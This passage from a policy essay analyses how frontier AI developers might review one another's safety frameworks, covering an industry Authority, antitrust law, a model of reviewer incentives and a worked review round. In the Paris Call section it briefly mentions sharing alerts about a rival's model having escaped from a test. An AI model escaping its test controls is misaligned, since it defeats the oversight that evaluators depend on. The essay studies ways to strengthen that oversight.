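This could happen in several ways. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need evaluation, and who may audit them. A small company would find the same audit harder to afford than Google would. If customers insisted on the Authority's approval, a nominally voluntary standard would become a condition of doing business. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a particular reason to worry because they can't promise to monitor every copy.

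Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, and the plan as reported would burden its founders first. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations and be subject to the standards only if their models became capable enough. But that may also leave them little say while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write rules that would later apply to them. The nuclear industry has almost the opposite problem, since INPO would like start-ups to join and many have not.

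To guard against this danger, the law forbids FINRA to burden competition more than its purposes require, and the SEC reviews FINRA's rules with that limit in mind. The three companies have given up federal oversight, so no official can tell them that a rule is unfair to Cohere. They could partly make up for this by giving smaller developers and the public seats on the board and by publishing draft rules for comment.

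### The older Forum and the Paris Call

The industry already has a body for frontier AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. It helps companies exchange information and develop good practices, but it doesn't inspect or punish its members. While they were members, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause and OpenAI shortened its list of risks. The Forum wasn't designed to prevent either change, but both suggest that regular meetings and shared research aren't enough to make a company keep a burdensome promise.

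The Authority is supposed to be more forceful than the Forum, with a direct role in testing and evaluation. One person who had worked with the Forum doubts that this will solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating a new organisation. The doubt seems fair while the Authority's penalties remain unsettled. If it can only make recommendations, the main difference from the Forum will be its clearer standards.

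In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). France and Canada were among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The White House accord is firmer on testing because it requires an auditor at every company by a fixed date, while "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to test. The alerts may be the more useful part of the Paris Call. A company that learned how a rival's model had escaped from a test could check its own tests for the same weakness, much as nuclear operators learn from each other's accidents.

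Membership differs between the arrangements. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, and Microsoft signed there but not at the White House. Of the three companies planning the Authority, only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all the other arrangements. A developer can therefore choose which commitments to make, and if it finds one group too demanding, it can point to its membership of another.

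## Which design features matter, and a review round among developers worked through

Developers can choose among several arrangements, so the details of a peer review matter as much as whether one exists. The eight cases differ in most of these details. In the table, "shared costs" means one member's accident or scandal hurts the others, and the last column covers conduct, not promises.

| Case | Who reviews | Access | Recommendations | Publication | Follow-up | Backstop | Shared costs | Measured change |
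|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN review | About 105 governments | Three documents and a short session | About a third specific | Everything | Next review, after 4.5 years | None | Weak | More trials and amnesties in review years, no less torture |
| OECD bribery reviews | Two countries and a secretariat | Questionnaire and visit | Mostly specific | Full report | Written report after two years | Weak | Weak | New laws, and less bribery in Vietnam relative to outsiders |
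| FATF | Assessors from other countries | Written rules and visit | Specific, with deadlines if listed | Ratings and lists | Three times a year if listed | Banks | Weak | Much faster lawmaking, poor results in practice |
| INPO | Permanent staff and other operators | Deep, on site | Specific | None | Continuous | Insurer and regulator | Strong | More reliable plants, cause uncertain |
| Responsible Care | The company itself, later certifiers | Management systems | General codes | Little | Yearly self-report | None in practice | Strong for accidents, weak for pollution | Safer plants, no less pollution |
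| OpenAI and Anthropic tests | The rival | Released models | Almost none | Both reports | None | None | Some | Corrections to tests |
| Outside reviewers | Non-profits | From public text to internal data | Specific criticisms | With redactions | Repeat reviews | None of their own | None for the reviewer | One revised risk argument |
| White House accord | Hired auditors | Undecided | None yet | Roadmaps only | First deadlines in December | None announced | Some | Too early |

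### What goes with change

Having a backstop is associated with change more consistently than any other design feature. FATF is backed by banks, and INPO by an insurer and a regulator. Responsible Care is an exception, since its members' plants became safer without a backstop. The danger itself may have served as one, because an accident hurts the company that has it.

Comparisons within a case are more trustworthy than comparisons between cases, because fewer other things differ. Bad FATF grades did little unless FATF then listed the country. Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution, and compulsory outside certification had no detectable average effect on either. All three comparisons suggest that a review works when the reviewed party loses something by failing, and that bringing in outsiders is not enough.

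Publication matters less than one might expect. INPO seems to have had more influence than the UN, even though the UN publishes every recommendation and INPO publishes none. Publication helps when readers can act on the information, as banks can with FATF's list. Specific recommendations probably help in a similar way, because people can check whether they have been carried out, which isn't possible with vague ones. They don't compel anyone, since governments refuse about half of them.

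Eight cases can't establish much more than this. The table has seven design features, which could combine in 128 ways even if each were simply present or absent. INPO has nearly all of them except publication, so its record can't show which ones matter. Groups also choose their own features. The nuclear operators accepted strict review because Three Mile Island had frightened them, and that fear might have made them more careful even without INPO. The table is therefore better at ruling out simple recipes, such as "publish everything" or "hire an auditor", than at proving any one feature works.

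### What is different about AI developers

Each developer would have only four possible critics, and if two or three of them kept quiet, the review could miss a serious problem. Those critics would also be direct rivals, unlike most of INPO's founders. A utility gives away little by showing a visitor how it trains its control-room operators, but a developer that shows a rival how it tests an unreleased model may reveal what the model can do and when it will go on sale.

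The hardest difference to design around is that AI developers move faster than the governments that existing peer reviews cover. A developer may release a new model within weeks of a review and rewrite its framework soon after. The UN's review cycle is longer than safety frameworks have existed, and even the OECD's two-year follow-up would come after several more models had been released. Reviewers of AI developers would have to make recommendations within weeks and, when the next model came out, check whether the developer had followed them. They should also concentrate on thresholds and procedures, which last longer than any one model.

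### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their possible benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

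Felstead thinks developers are unlikely to face serious legal trouble for testing each other's models or sharing accident reports. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, since a court could treat it as competitors agreeing to produce less. Felstead also considers a scheme in which one auditor tests every developer's models, and if any developer fails, the others must pause some of their work. That could also count as a restriction on output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue that the rule of reason should apply.

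A peer review could create an antitrust problem by accident. If Google's reviewers recommended that Meta delay a model and Meta agreed, a plaintiff could claim that two competitors had agreed to limit what one of them sells. Reviewers would be safer recommending a threshold or a safeguard and leaving the company to decide alone when to release, because a company that pauses by its own decision has made no agreement. Reviewers should also avoid learning about prices, release dates and product plans, because such information can help rivals collude.

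A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 shows the legal risk is real. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Dario Amodei had proposed a slowdown and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs cite no internal documents.

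The case may well fail, since agreeing in public that a slowdown would be good falls short of agreeing to slow down. But a peer review would produce far more documents than an exchange of essays and posts, and the plaintiffs want triple damages.

Developers could get some antitrust protection without a new law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that joint research ventures and standards bodies are judged under the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who advised the sponsors of a new bill, objects that researchers in a hurry rarely have the formal contract the 1993 act requires, and that official opinions often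 take months. These objections are good ones for an emergency but weaker for a peer review, which would have a written agreement and a schedule. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that the companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The developers lack official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. Even the old guidelines would not have settled the matter. Felstead notes that they presumed a collaboration lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. The five leading developers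 would probably fail both tests.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would go further. It would let competitors share information and assistance to reduce certain AI risks, including chemical and biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. Competitors could agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department beforehand, but the public would not see the notice.

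The part of the bill on sharing information would cover most of a peer review, but it doesn't permit boycotts. If the group suspended a member and urged customers to avoid it, the member could argue that this was a boycott. Suspension, INPO's last resort, might therefore be its hardest feature to copy.

The government has shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal view, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for one while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.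 One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors.

Another of these experts doubted that courts or agencies may excuse a loss of competition on safety grounds. Just Security agrees that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason. The developers' best defence would therefore be that their review leaves competition intact. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would offer reasonable protection from federal enforcers, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

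### A reviewer's choice in numbers

Suppose a reviewer from one developer discovers a serious weakness at another. Reporting it is worth *s* to the reviewer's company because the industry becomes safer, and *g* because a rival is embarrassed. But with probability *p* the rival retaliates, at a cost of *r*, perhaps by writing a harsh review next time or cutting off access to its models. Candour pays if

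*s* + *g* > *p* × *r*.

With the invented values *s* = 2, *g* = 0 and *r* = 6, a 0.5 chance of retaliation gives an expected loss of 3, so silence is the better choice. If the chance is 0.2, the expected loss is only 1.2 and candour is better. The two choices are equally good when the chance of retaliation is one in three.

A mixed team can lower *p* by not attributing its findings to individual members. Suppose two of its four members come from developers and two from an outside evaluator. The reviewed company still has a 50% chance of retaliating, but it has to guess whom to blame. If it picks one of the four at random, each member faces a 12.5% chance of retaliation, for an expected loss of 0.75. But hiding the names doesn't help if the company punishes every developer on the team, or if it can tell from the finding who wrote it.

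The choice of who reviews whom can also limit retaliation. Suppose the five developers sit in a ring and each reviews the next two. The ten reviews then cover each of the ten pairs of developers once, so no company reviews one that reviews it. A company could still retaliate in other ways, but not by writing a harsh review of its critic. If one developer left and the remaining four still reviewed two each, there would be eight reviews but only six pairs, so in at least two pairs the developers would have to review each other.

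Anonymity has a drawback when *g* is large. An exaggerated finding makes nobody safer, so its *s* is 0, but it can still embarrass a rival. This embarrassment has an assumed value of 1 in the table.

| Finding | *s* + *g* | *p* × *r* | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, author known | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | Neither |
| True, author hidden | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.125 × 6 = 0.75 | Reporting it |
| Exaggerated, author known | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | Silence |
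| Exaggerated, author hidden | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.125 × 6 = 0.75 | Reporting it |

Hiding who wrote a finding protects unfair critics as well as honest ones. One remedy is to tell the secretariat who wrote each finding and have an outside member check the evidence before the reviewed company sees the finding. If this check catches half of the exaggerations, and the reviewer's company receives a penalty of 2 each time, perhaps by losing its place on the next team, the expected loss from exaggerating rises from 0.75 to 1.75. The company then no longer benefits from exaggerating.

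Reviewers may also wait for someone else to speak. If *g* is 0 and a colleague has a 70% chance of reporting the weakness anyway, one reviewer's speaking up adds only 30% of *s*, or 0.6. That is less than the expected loss of 0.75, so even an anonymous reviewer would keep quiet. Permanent staff help because reporting problems is their job.

Finally, *s* depends on whether the reviewed company acts on what reviewers tell it. If it ignores half of it, *s* falls from 2 to 1, and candour no longer leaves a reviewer better off, even when the chance of retaliation is 0.2. A backstop therefore pushes the reviewed company to act and also gives reviewers a reason to be honest.

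Real reviewers are less calculating than those in the model. An engineer on loan may report a danger out of professional pride, and governments in the UN review were no gentler in the years when they faced a review themselves. The model is still useful for comparing designs because it shows which of the four quantities each rule changes.

### One recommendation from start to finish

In this example, the five developers are A to E, and D and E review A. D and E each lend one engineer, an outside evaluator supplies two people, and a small permanent secretariat writes the report. The companies, dates and wording are invented.

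In November, the team reads A's safety framework, in which A promises stronger safeguards for any model that gives "substantial help" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. To test whether the phrase is definite, the two outsiders give an older model's test results to six qualified people, who work separately. Three conclude that the model crossed the threshold and three that it did not. The threshold therefore fails the British government's standard that observers with the same information should agree.

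The engineers from D and E don't see these results, which might reveal too much about A's models. They contribute practical experience. D has run a trial comparing novices who use its model with novices who have only a search engine. Its engineer knows that the trial took six weeks and what it cost, so A can't easily claim that such a trial is unworkable.

In December, the team makes its recommendation:

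- By March 1, A should define "substantial help" as a stated increase in the success rate of novices who use the model over those who use a search engine.
- A should publish its reasons for choosing that number.
- If A wants to release a model before the trial is finished, it should treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

The last point addresses a problem Anthropic had when stronger models were on sale before its slow laboratory trials ended. It also lets A set the release date, so the reviewers don't become party to an agreement to delay.

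A has four weeks to accept or note each point, and must explain any refusal. It answers without asking what D and E plan to do with their own frameworks. Suppose it accepts all three points and publishes the new definition on February 26. In the UN review, a government could report success at this stage and face no follow-up for years.

Here, A's next release triggers a check. When A launches a model in April, the outside evaluator asks for the trial results, the date they arrived and the record of the release decision. It finds that A launched the model eleven days before the trial ended, without the stronger safeguards. A had changed its framework as promised but broke the new rule the first time it applied, so the evaluator rates the recommendation as partly implemented.

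A gets ten days to correct errors of fact, but can't veto the finding. The secretariat then publishes a short statement without the test results and sends the full version to A's board. If A hasn't added the safeguards within 30 days, the secretariat also informs state regulators and any insurers and large customers that have asked for such notices. Each decides separately what to do, which reduces the risk of a boycott claim.

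Under the new wording, A's departure from its framework is a specific breach of California's law, with a date. Under the old wording, A could have argued that the help was not "substantial". A peer review with no power to punish can therefore create a legally enforceable commitment, if the developer writes the recommendation into its framework. If A had refused in January, the public would have learned its reasons, but no regulator could have acted on them.

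A stronger federal backstop is possible but far from certain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a proposal for licensed outside auditors and a penalty of $1 million per violation, a small sum for frontier AI developers.

### Where ritual compliance could enter

Every step of this round has an empty version that would produce the same documents.

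| Step | Empty version | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to examine | A steers the team towards its best work | The report never mentions the vaguest thresholds |
| Recommendation | The team asks A to "keep improving" its definitions | There is no date and nothing to test |
| Answer | A accepts only what it already planned | A's earlier internal plans contain the same steps |
| New threshold | A sets the number so high that no model will reach it | Models that A already treats as dangerous fall below it |
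| Check | The evaluator confirms that the new wording exists | Nobody examines a release decision |
| Escalation | The secretariat keeps extending the deadline | The same recommendation returns next year |

The new threshold is the most likely source of trouble, because A would look more rigorous while promising less. The outsiders can guard against this by applying the proposed threshold to older models before the team accepts it. Comparing A's answer with its earlier plans would be harder, because A would have to hand over those plans before the review began. But without them, nobody could tell whether the recommendation had changed anything.

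### Compared with outside review alone

The outside evaluator found the vague threshold, checked the release and reported the breach, so it could have carried out almost the whole round without D and E. With no rivals on the team, A could have shown the evaluator more, and the developers would have faced less antitrust risk. The evaluator also has no framework of its own for A to attack in return, although A could still punish it by restricting its access.

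Security is another argument for leaving rivals out. Any reviewer can leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping sensitive papers in supervised rooms. These would work with a rival's engineers too, but the engineers would still remember any useful ideas when they returned to work. Homewood and colleagues also note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Employees would probably be more reluctant to tell a competitor.

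The peers do add two things. They know from experience what a safeguard costs and how long a test takes, which outsiders can only estimate. Making a recommendation also exposes their own companies to scrutiny. Once D's engineer has told A to define its threshold, people will ask why D's own framework is vague. A recommendation to one developer can therefore put pressure on three, which an outside evaluator's recommendation could not do.

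These advantages matter much more for judging whether a framework is good enough than for checking whether a developer has followed it, which mainly requires access and independence. A sensible division of labour would give the outsiders all the compliance work and bring in peers only to discuss thresholds and safeguards.

Outside review has weaknesses too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors could. But under that framework, the government's evaluator couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran late. As with peer review, someone else would have to impose consequences.

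The developers could run a small trial to test whether review by rivals adds enough to justify the effort. Each framework has sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, or about fifteen sections across five companies. An outside evaluator could review all fifteen, and rivals could also review seven chosen by lottery. Independent judges would then compare the recommendations, and a year later the resulting changes, without knowing which sections the rivals had reviewed. Fifteen sections are too few to detect a small benefit, but they should be enough to show whether the rivals noticed anything important that the evaluator had missed.
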